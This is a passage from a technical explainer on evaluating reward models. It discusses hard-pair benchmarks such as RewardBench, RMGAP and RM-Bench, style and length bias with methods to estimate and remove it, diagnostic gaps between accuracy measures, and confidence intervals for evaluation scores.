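Harder material explains only part of the drop of about 20 points from the first RewardBench. If score errors are independent, a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score 78% when the chosen answer must beat three rejected ones. For such a model, the change of format alone could therefore explain about 12 of the 20 points. Comparing each chosen answer with one randomly picked rejected answer would separate the two effects, because it would give a pairwise accuracy on the new data.

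Some of the drop may also reflect overfitting to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed less closely for outside models than for models they had trained, and they suggest that developers may have optimized for the first version.

Focus uses the same kind of trap as LLMBar. Several of the best reward models of 2024 failed on most of LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, yet the top model now picks the right answer out of four on 98.4% of the Focus prompts. The two sets contain different pairs, so comparing these figures gives only a rough measure of progress. But a pair that was hard for one year's models may be easy for the next year's, so calling a pair hard requires saying when. The model that scored 98.4% on Focus still fails on a third of the prompts that test precise instruction following.

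### Answers that are wrong only for this prompt

*RMGAP*, published in May 2026, instead makes pairs hard by using rejected answers that fit the prompt less well but are not supposed to be worse in general.

For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that vary in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels for each. A language model then wrote four versions of the prompt, each calling for a different one of the answers. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a prompt that asks for precise legal wording, while a long casual explanation suits one about a safety workshop for teenagers. Each version of the prompt also has two paraphrases.

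This design prevents a fixed preference for one style from raising the score. Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order. For any two answers, it will be right when the prompt calls for the one it ranks higher and wrong when it calls for the other, so its pairwise accuracy is exactly 50%. Its best-of-N accuracy is 25%.

Current models do better than that, but not by a wide margin:

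| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers at once | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rating each answer separately | 43.8% | 20.0% |

If the Skywork model's comparisons were independent, its pairwise accuracy would imply a best-of-N accuracy of 34%. Assuming independent errors in the scores instead gives 47%, which is much closer to the measured 49.2%. Qwen2.5-7B scores lower than a model that ignores the prompt would, probably because it often gives two answers the same rating and *RMGAP* counts ties as errors.

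Paraphrasing adds a further difficulty. Qwen3-235B is as accurate as the Skywork model, but it ranks the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt only 16.3% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the Skywork model.

### Selecting pairs by failure

An evaluator can also run existing models on a large pool of pairs and keep the pairs they get wrong. PPE uses a milder, related method. For its correctness test, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* dropped most questions that the answering model got right in fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its 32 attempts. This filter is based on the answering model's results, so it doesn't directly penalize any reward model. Filtering by reward models' own errors creates three problems.

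Choosing hard examples by keeping the pairs that one model gets wrong biases the comparison against that model. Suppose that models A and B each order 80% of 1,000 pairs correctly and that their errors are independent. If the evaluator keeps the 200 pairs that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on the hard set and B scores about 80%. Filtering with B reverses the result. Models that share training data with the filtering model will also do badly, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

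Wrong labels also collect in the hard set. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong and that the filter model truly orders 90% of pairs correctly. It will disagree with about 95 of the 950 correct labels and about 45 of the 50 wrong ones. The hard set then has 140 pairs, and 32% of its labels are wrong, up from 5% in the pool. A better filter makes this worse:

| True accuracy of the filter model | Pairs in the hard set | Share of wrong labels | Score of a perfect reward model |
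|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 140 | 32% | 68% |
| 98% | 68 | 72% | 28% |

Keeping only pairs that several models get wrong can concentrate the bad labels further. With three filter models that are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, about 37 pairs would remain, and 36 of them would have wrong labels. Real models share many errors, so the effect is usually smaller. People should recheck the labels after selection, without seeing the original ones.

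This problem is smaller for pairs built to be hard, because the label follows from how the evaluator made the answers. Annotators for *RMB* checked a sample from RewardBench and agreed with 72.4% of the Chat Hard labels, only slightly fewer than the 74.8% for its helpfulness pairs overall.

Finally, scores on the selected pairs can rise by chance. Suppose a language-model judge is always right on 800 pairs and guesses on the other 200. In a first run it gets about 100 wrong, and these become the hard set. In a second run it guesses again and gets about 50 of them right. Its score on the hard set rises from 0 to about 50%, even though the judge has not improved. A reward model with fixed parameters gives the same scores each time, but a new version trained from a different random starting point can show this effect too. An evaluator should therefore rerun or retrain the old model as a control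 before concluding that a new one is better.

### Checking a claimed hard set

Before relying on a hard-example accuracy, a reader can check the following:

- The selection rule. It should say whether the difficulty lies in the prompt, the answers, the label or the number of rejected answers.
- The scores by subset. An average such as Chat Hard's can combine 92% on one kind of pair with 31% on another.
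- The chance level and the treatment of ties, particularly when prompts have different numbers of rejected answers.
- The label quality within the hard set. Agreement figures for the whole benchmark may be too favourable.
- Any models used for filtering, and whether they or close relatives appear in the ranking.
- The results of simple baselines, such as always choosing the longer answer.
- A comparison set from the same source without the supposed difficulty. If models do equally well on both, as with PPE's hard and easy prompts, the rule has not selected harder pairs.
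- The number of pairs and the date. A small set gives uncertain scores, and newer models may already have mastered an old one.

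## What does accuracy on style-misleading pairs show?

People comparing two answers tend to choose the longer one. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer wins 56 to 63% of comparisons in open preference datasets. A reward model trained on such data may score longer answers higher even when they are wrong.

The Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer gave a rough measure of this problem, but they may differ from the other pairs in more than length. RM-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, deliberately varies the style of each answer.

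### The construction of RM-Bench

Each prompt in *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes with a correct answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote both answers wherever possible, so that a reward model can't score well just by recognising the style of a stronger language model.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | A factually correct answer | The same answer with a factual error that GPT-4o inserted on instruction |
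| Mathematics | 529 | An attempt with the right result | An attempt with the wrong result |
| Code | 228 | An attempt that passes the tests | An attempt that fails them |
| Safety | 441 | Help with a harmless request, or refusal of a harmful one | Refusal of a harmless request, or help with a harmful one |

For the harmful requests, the wrong answers come from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, since GPT-4o would normally refuse.

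GPT-4o's answers are usually detailed and use Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bold text and lists, so the team treated the original answers as the richest of three styles. To get the other two, they asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without changing the content, and then to summarise the detailed plain text into a concise version.

With three versions of each answer, there are nine ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one:

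| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Let $a_{st}$ be the plain accuracy on pairs in which the chosen answer has style $s$ and the rejected answer has style $t$, with the styles numbered 1 to 3 from concise to detailed with Markdown. Then

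$$\text{Easy} = \frac13\sum_{s>t} a_{st}, \qquad \text{Normal} = \frac13\sum_{s=t} a_{st}, \qquad \text{Hard} = \frac13\sum_{s<t} a_{st}.$$

A preference for rich style leads to the correct answer in an Easy pair and to the wrong one in a Hard pair. All three accuracies use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from the versions of the answers, not harder questions. The overall score weights the four domains equally, despite their different sizes.

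One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A correct one-sentence answer says that it illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong version differs only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition." The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct answer a score of 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a vague closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

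### Results from 2024

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are four of the 20 with the highest averages:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

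The Skywork model had the highest average but ordered fewer than half of the Hard pairs correctly. Its Hard accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on Hard.

Liu, Yao and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, but the Skywork model can often tell a correct answer from a wrong one when both have the same style. On Hard pairs, style can affect the score more than correctness does.

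The average can hide a bias toward richer style. A reward model that ignored correctness and always scored the richer style higher would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal (by chance) and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Hard accuracy alone can also mislead. SOLAR had the best Hard score in the top 20, but it did worse on Easy than on Hard, so it seems to favour plainer answers. An unbiased reward model would have roughly the same accuracy on all three kinds of pair.

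### Estimating the style bonus

A simple model can separate the effect of style from the ability to recognise correct answers, though it is only an illustration and RM-Bench doesn't use it. Suppose the score gap between a correct and a wrong answer has two parts. The first is a content signal that varies across pairs, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The second is a fixed bonus $b$ for the answer with the richer style. The bonus goes to the correct answer on Easy pairs, goes to the wrong one on Hard pairs, and cancels out on Normal pairs.

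With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the shares of pairs with a positive score gap are

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu+b}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-b}{\sigma}\right).$$

The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy back into a number of standard deviations, called a normal quantile. Half the difference between the Easy and Hard quantiles gives the style bonus, and half their sum gives the mean content signal:

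$$\frac{b}{\sigma} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})}{2}, \qquad \frac{\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{Easy}) + \Phi^{-1}(\text{Hard})}{2}.$$

For the Skywork model, the quantiles are 1.23 and −0.09, so the bonus is (1.23 + 0.09)/2, or 0.66 standard deviations. The mean content signal is 0.57.

| Reward model | Style bonus | Content signal | Normal accuracy, predicted | Normal accuracy, measured |
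|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.57 | 71.6% | 74.7% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 0.36 | 0.52 | 69.7% | 71.4% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 0.86 | 0.46 | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | −0.16 | 0.35 | 63.6% | 67.6% |

Skywork and Nemotron differ by only 0.6 points in average accuracy, but Skywork's style bonus is almost twice Nemotron's. In this model, Hard accuracy is 50% when the bonus equals the mean content signal. Skywork's bonus is slightly larger than its mean content signal, while Nemotron's is smaller than its own.

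The calculation also shows why a large bias has little effect on the average. If Skywork had no style bonus but the same content signal, Easy accuracy would fall from 89.0% to 71.6% and Hard accuracy would rise from 46.6% to 71.6%. The average of the three accuracies would rise by only about 2.5 points.

The estimates don't use the accuracies on Normal pairs, so predicting those accuracies is a way to check the estimates. The predictions are 2 to 4 points too low for all four reward models. A bonus that varies from pair to pair could explain this, because it would add spread to the Easy and Hard score gaps but not to the Normal ones. In that case, the true average bonus would be somewhat larger than the estimate. A single normal distribution is also a rough approximation because the data combine four very different domains.

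### Hard accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The best later models have nearly solved the problem RM-Bench measures. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a series of reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best of them scores 93.5% on Hard, twice the score of the 2024 Skywork model. Its scores on Easy and Hard differ by 4.1 points, compared with 42.4 for the 2024 model.

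Other recent models still have a large gap. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) trained several reward models on about 40,500 human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer3 dataset. Some calculate the score from the last token, as usual. Their own method, AdaJudge, also uses averages over the whole answer and learns how to combine them. The last column shows the style bonus from the simple model above.

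| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best model | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 0.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 82.6% | 0.44 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% | 0.59 |
| AdaJudge, Qwen3-8B | 93.5% | 76.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% | 0.85 |
| Last token, Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 73.9% | 34.8% | 67.3% | 0.94 |
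| AdaJudge, Phi-3.5-mini | 92.2% | 66.0% | 21.1% | 59.8% | 1.11 |
| Last token, Phi-3.5-mini | 79.1% | 60.2% | 34.7% | 58.0% | 0.60 |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the last-token model of Miao and colleagues both build on Qwen3-8B. They are almost equally accurate on Easy pairs, but the Skywork model is 35 points more accurate on Hard pairs. The most likely reason is its training data, although differences in training method may also have contributed.

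The Skywork series was trained on 26 million preference pairs. For a smaller core set, human annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before they chose an answer. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also repeatedly searched for new pairs similar to those their current reward model got wrong. Language models then labelled these pairs, using the human judgements as examples. The team used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the improvement did not require a special loss to counter style bias.

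Most of the rise in Hard accuracy seems to come from better recognition of correct answers. Between the 2024 Skywork model and the best model of 2025, the estimated content signal rose from 0.57 to 1.75, while the style bonus fell from 0.66 to 0.23. The stronger content signal alone would have raised Hard accuracy from 46.6% to about 86%, compared with about 63% for the smaller style bonus alone.

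With Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, AdaJudge raised average accuracy by 1.8 points over last-token scoring. Hard accuracy fell by 13.6 points, while Easy accuracy rose by 13.1 and Normal accuracy by 5.8. The reward model's estimated style bonus almost doubled, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that AdaJudge had improved the model.

Training on labels alone can make this kind of bias worse. *RightDiff* trained a language model to explain its comparisons before choosing an answer. When the training rewarded only the correct final choice, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct choices made for the wrong reasons also rose, from 11.5% to 21.6%. Adding a reward for naming the relevant differences between the answers raised accuracy on RM-Bench to 76.1%.

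A high Hard score rules out only a strong preference for length or Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention a reward model that gave higher scores to code alone than to code with an explanation, a bias their benchmark doesn't cover. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, for other biases on reasoning and knowledge questions.

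### Reward models with several objectives

Developers can limit style bias by scoring style separately. A multi-objective reward model predicts several ratings for each answer, such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity, and combines them into one score. Developers can give verbosity a low or negative weight in that score.

Multi-objective reward models do relatively poorly on Easy and Normal pairs, according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They compared two such models, Nemotron-340B-Reward and ArmoRM, with seven single-objective models that had similar RewardBench scores. The multi-objective models averaged 81.8% on Easy, 71.1% on Normal and 53.1% on Hard, while the single-objective models averaged 85.1%, 72.8% and 48.8%. Only two multi-objective models were tested, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern.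 Two of the seven single-objective models also scored within 0.3 points of ArmoRM on Easy.

Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the score gap into two parts:

$$\Delta r = \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{utility}} w_k\,\Delta h_k \;+\; \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{style}} w_k\,\Delta h_k.$$

Here $\Delta h_k$ is the chosen answer's rating on attribute $k$ minus the rejected answer's, and $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute. The utility attributes are correctness, helpfulness and coherence, and the style attributes are verbosity and complexity. On Easy pairs the chosen answer is longer, so a negative weight on verbosity counts against it and can make the rejected answer score higher. On Normal pairs the style ratings should cancel out, but errors in the predicted ratings leave random differences that can outweigh a small difference in utility.

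To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a multi-objective model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 20,000 human-rated answers. On Normal pairs, the average difference in verbosity was zero, as it should be, but the differences had a variance of 0.55. They then trained a model that uses the same internal representation of the answer to produce both the separate ratings and an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. This reduced the variance to 0.08.

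The correctness ratings in the same experiment point to a more basic problem. The table shows the average normalised difference between the chosen and the rejected answer:

| Attribute and training | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, ratings only | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Correctness, joint training | +0.43 | +0.43 | +0.44 |
| Helpfulness, ratings only | −0.11 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
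| Helpfulness, joint training | +0.57 | +0.43 | +0.28 |

Without joint training, the model's correctness rating did not, on average, distinguish correct from wrong answers of the same style. The plainer answer got a higher correctness rating in both the Easy and the Hard pairs, so the separate verbosity rating had failed to keep style out of the correctness rating. After joint training, correct answers were rated about 0.43 higher than wrong ones, whatever their style.

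Joint training also raised the multi-objective score on RM-Bench from 52.0% to 64.4% for a model based on Mistral 7B, but only from 51.8% to 54.1% for one based on the smaller Gemma 2B. Nemotron, a larger model, has a similar difficulty. When Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted its correctness and verbosity ratings, correct and wrong answers formed separate groups only in the safety domain.

### Removing the bias

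In 2026, two teams used the three accuracies to test whether they could reduce style bias. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes a trained reward model without retraining it. The team first had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and then remove the formatting without changing the words. A reward model without format bias should give both versions about the same score.

The team next used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they measured how much more active it was with Markdown than without, and how much this difference varied across the 500 pairs. They set the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences to zero and recalculated the reward model's score from the edited activity. Most of the features related to format were in the model's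 first few layers.

Across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points. Tulu-3-8B-RM gained 10.3 points on Hard but lost 5.5 on Easy and 0.2 on Normal, so its average across the three rose by 1.6. The method suppresses the reaction to Markdown but not to length. In one of the three kinds of Hard comparison, neither answer contains Markdown.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet change the training data instead. Their method, called patterning, gives each preference pair a new weight and then trains the reward model again. To find the weights, they estimate how the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs would respond if a given training pair counted slightly more. They sample many slightly altered versions of the reward model and calculate

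$$\chi = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\,\big[\phi,\; \ell - L\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the loss on one of the three groups, $\ell$ the loss on the training pair and $L$ the average training loss. If the altered versions that do well on the training pair also tend to do well on Hard pairs, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The team then solves for the set of weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss.

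They applied this to a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, with two sets of targets. One set has a target for each of the three groups, and the other has separate targets for each group in five subject areas. The accuracies are averages over five training runs.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | RewardBench 2 | Style bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% | 0.67 |
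| Patterning, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% | 0.23 |
| Patterning, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% | 0.43 |

With three targets, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the average hardly changed. The estimated style bonus fell by about two thirds. With 15 targets, Easy accuracy fell less and the average improved, but the RewardBench 2 score fell by 4.3 points.

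The gains on RM-Bench are partly due to the design, because the team used losses on that benchmark to choose the weights. RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy there fell in both versions. This doesn't necessarily mean the reward models became worse, since RewardBench 2 may contain pairs in which style helps. But the results give no evidence that removing this bias improves accuracy elsewhere.

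As a side effect, the version with three targets did much worse on harmless requests that sound dangerous. The weights helped the researchers trace most of this drop to a small class of training pairs, and they confirmed the cause by changing how they treated those pairs. Weights from the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a Llama model.

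### Is style part of quality?

A preference for fuller answers isn't always a mistake. Someone who asks about Schrödinger's cat may want more than one sentence, and headings make a long explanation easier to follow. Liu, Yao and colleagues explain GPT-4o's detailed, formatted answers by saying the model is well aligned with human preference. If people do value this style, the ground-truth reward should include a style bonus too.

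Such a bonus would not make a wrong answer correct, and in mathematics and code few users would prefer a well-presented wrong result or a program that fails its tests to a short correct answer. The 2024 Skywork model had its very low Hard scores in these two domains, so a legitimate preference for detail can't justify them.

The objection is stronger for chat. The concise correct answers average 40 tokens, while the wrong answers with Markdown average 489. A user might learn more from a long answer with one error than from a single correct sentence, especially if the error is minor. Under the benchmark's labels, any factual error makes an answer the wrong one. For some chat pairs, a reward model that scores the fuller answer higher may match many users' preferences.

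What counts as good style also depends on the request. *RightDiff* treats length and formatting as irrelevant to the comparison unless the prompt specifies them. This is a sensible rule for judging correctness, but users often have style preferences they don't state.

A second objection is that the rewriting changed more than style. In the safety domain, removing Markdown from the correct answers reduced their average length from 385 to 172 tokens, and formatting symbols can hardly make up more than half of a text. In the published answers about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison, while the plain-text version mentions none of them. A reward model that scores the Markdown version higher may be responding to its fuller explanation.

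Summarising can also make a label wrong, because the summary of a wrong answer may be correct if it leaves out the error. Two of the three Easy comparisons use a concise rejected answer, but none of the Hard ones do, so this would mainly lower Easy accuracy. Hard accuracy has the opposite problem, since two of its three comparisons use a concise chosen answer that may have lost useful reasoning. Even the Normal comparisons are not perfectly matched, since the detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than the detailed correct ones.

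These changes probably explain some, but not all, of the gap between Easy and Hard. Sun and colleagues used pairs with the same words but different formatting to choose which features to suppress, and they checked 50 of the pairs by hand. Suppressing those features raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average. At least part of the low Hard accuracy must therefore come from the reward models responding to formatting itself.

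An evaluator can measure the bonus directly by comparing a reward model's scores for the same correct answer with and without Markdown. To judge whether the bonus is too large, the evaluator would also need people's ratings of both versions. If people rate the formatted version slightly higher, the ideal bonus is small but not zero. RM-Bench already has three versions of every correct answer, but its three accuracies only compare correct answers with wrong ones.

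## What do the gaps between the measures say about a model's failures?

On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy revealed a preference for rich style that neither figure showed alone. Evaluators can use other gaps the same way, but a gap usually has more than one possible explanation. For each pattern, the table therefore includes a rival explanation and a check to distinguish the two explanations.

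| Pattern | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-weighted accuracy above plain accuracy | The errors lie mostly in near-ties | Many labels on close pairs are wrong | Have people relabel a sample of the close pairs |
| Margin-weighted accuracy below plain accuracy | The model misses large differences in quality | Margins are larger in a domain where the model is weak | Compare the two measures within each domain |
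| High Easy, low Hard | The model relies on a surface feature such as length | The rewriting changed the content as well as the style | Change only that feature in an answer and score it again |
| Hard well below 50% | A bias systematically reverses the order | The labels are systematically reversed | Relabel a sample without showing the original labels |
| Low Normal | The model does not detect the difference in content | The rewriting removed the error from the wrong answer | Have experts judge the same pairs |
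| High pairwise accuracy, low best-of-N accuracy | One attractive wrong answer often wins | The model gives all the answers nearly the same score | Count which wrong answers win, and measure the spread of scores |

Because most reward models do better on clear pairs, a weighted figure below the plain one is less common and deserves more attention.

Random label flips can't push Hard accuracy well below 50%. Systematically reversed labels are also unlikely to explain the 2024 Skywork model's very low Hard scores in mathematics and code, because Liu and colleagues labelled the answers in both subjects automatically, using known results and unit tests.

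Normal accuracy helps to interpret a low Hard accuracy. If Normal accuracy is 75%, the model can often identify the correct answer, but style outweighs correctness in its Hard scores. If Normal accuracy is close to 50%, removing the style bias would raise Hard accuracy only to about 50%.

Accuracy normally drops somewhat from pairwise to best-of-N, but the drop can be unusually large when a model's scores are nearly constant. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined eight groups of four answers from a policy in training. One judge, which had done well on a fixed test set, gave nearly the same score to all four answers in every group.

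### A worked profile

Suppose that an evaluator tests a reward model on 300 invented prompts, 100 each from chat, code and mathematics. Each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, of which one is shorter than the correct answer, one about as long and one longer. Annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for one mathematics prompt:

| Answer | Words | Rating | Score | Preference margin | Score gap |
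|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 5 | 1.4 | – | – |
| Wrong, shorter | 50 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Wrong, similar length | 85 | 4 | 1.1 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Wrong, longer | 210 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | −0.6 |

The model orders two of the three pairs correctly, so its plain accuracy on this prompt is 67%. Its margin-weighted accuracy is (3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 3), or 57%. Best-of-N fails on this prompt because the longer wrong answer has the highest score. By analogy with RM-Bench, a pair is Easy if the wrong answer is shorter than the correct one, Normal if their lengths are similar and Hard if the wrong answer is longer.

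The 300 prompts give 900 pairs. To keep the arithmetic simple, half have a margin of 1 and half a margin of 3.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 657 of 900 pairs | 73.0% |
| Margin-weighted accuracy | 1,267 of 1,800 margin points | 70.4% |
| Easy | 268 of 300 pairs | 89.3% |
| Normal | 222 of 300 pairs | 74.0% |
| Hard | 167 of 300 pairs | 55.7% |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 141 of 300 prompts | 47.0% |

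At face value, the model appears to miss large differences in quality and favour long answers. The evaluator then splits the results by domain. The last column gives the best-of-N accuracy expected from the plain accuracy if the errors in the scores were independent and the three wrong answers were equally attractive.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard | Plain | Margin-weighted | Best-of-N | Best-of-N, expected |
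|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 82% | 74% | 82.0% | 83.3% | 64% | 64% |
| Code | 88% | 80% | 72% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 62% | 61% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 60% | 21% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 15% | 32% |

Within each domain, margin-weighted accuracy is slightly higher than plain accuracy. Overall, it is lower, because 270 of the 300 mathematics pairs have a margin of 3, compared with 150 of the code pairs and 30 of the chat pairs. Weighting by margin therefore gives mathematics 47% of the total weight instead of a third. The lower overall figure reflects the model's poor accuracy in mathematics rather than a general weakness on pairs with large margins.

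Most of the length effect is in mathematics too. Hard accuracy there is 21%, far below chance, while in chat and code it is only 16 points below Easy accuracy. Best-of-N accuracy in mathematics is less than half the expected figure. The model fails to pick the correct answer on 85 mathematics prompts, and on 74 of them it gives the longer wrong answer the highest score.

The evaluator next groups the Hard mathematics pairs by difference in length. The model orders 16 of 50 pairs correctly when the wrong solution is less than twice as long as the correct one, and 5 of 50 when it is at least twice as long. This fits a preference for length, but long wrong solutions may also look convincing because they show more steps.

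To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator pads the correct solutions to the length of the wrong ones, without adding any reasoning, and rescores them. If Hard accuracy in mathematics rises from 21% to about 60%, its level when the solutions are similar in length, length was the main cause. If it stays near 21%, the model is responding to something else in the long solutions.

Suppose the model's accuracy in mathematics rises to 58% when the solutions being compared are matched in length. The model then has two separate faults in mathematics. It strongly favours longer solutions, and it is poor at detecting errors. Training that removed only the preference for length would leave its accuracy at about 60%.

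### Confidence intervals

A test set is a sample of the prompts that the evaluator could have used, and a different sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For $n$ independent pairs and an accuracy of $a$,

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = a \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}.$$

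If a reward model scores 70% on 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.8 points. If evaluators drew many such test sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy over all possible pairs. Halving the width takes four times as many pairs.

Published intervals for reward models are still uncommon, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports intervals of about ±3 points for accuracies measured on roughly 1,000 pairs each.

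The simple formula is less reliable for small subsets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. It fails completely when a model gets every pair right, because the standard error is then zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for $z = 1.96$ is

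$$\frac{a + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The Wilson interval runs from 88% to 100% for a model that orders 28 of 28 pairs correctly. It runs from 14% to 30% for the 21% accuracy on the Hard mathematics pairs in the example, so chance can't explain that result.

A gap between two measures needs its own interval, because the measures use the same pairs and tend to rise and fall together. In the example, margin-weighted accuracy is 2.6 points below plain accuracy. Plain accuracy alone has an interval of ±2.9 points even if all 900 pairs are independent, but under the same assumption the interval for the gap is only ±1.4 points.

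The bootstrap gives such an interval without a special formula. The evaluator draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all, then recalculates both measures and the gap between them. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses this method for the difference between a language model's accuracies on two versions of the same questions. The paper notes that the interval doesn't cover how the result would change with other datasets or models.

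*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question. A reward model with fixed parameters has only data noise, while a language model judge that samples its verdicts has both. Neither kind of noise includes variation between training runs, which matters when comparing training methods.

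### Several comparisons from one prompt

The chat domain of RM-Bench has 129 prompts, and each of its three accuracies uses three comparisons per prompt. These 387 comparisons are not independent. If a model doesn't notice the factual error in an answer, it will probably miss it in the other versions of that answer too. With $M$ prompts, $k$ comparisons per prompt and an average correlation of $\rho$ between the results for the same prompt,

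$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{Mk}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)}.$$

At 50% accuracy, the interval is ±5.0 points if the three results are uncorrelated, ±7.0 if the correlation is 0.5, and ±8.6 if they always agree. In the last case, the extra comparisons add no information and the test has only 129 independent observations. (The RM-Bench paper also gives the number of chat prompts as 183, which would narrow the range to between ±4.2 and ±7.2.)

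An evaluator can avoid estimating $\rho$ by resampling whole prompts in the bootstrap, which keeps the three comparisons for each prompt together. For an average over several domains, the evaluator should resample within each domain to keep its number of prompts fixed. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions from several benchmarks to estimate how stable its ranking of language models is.

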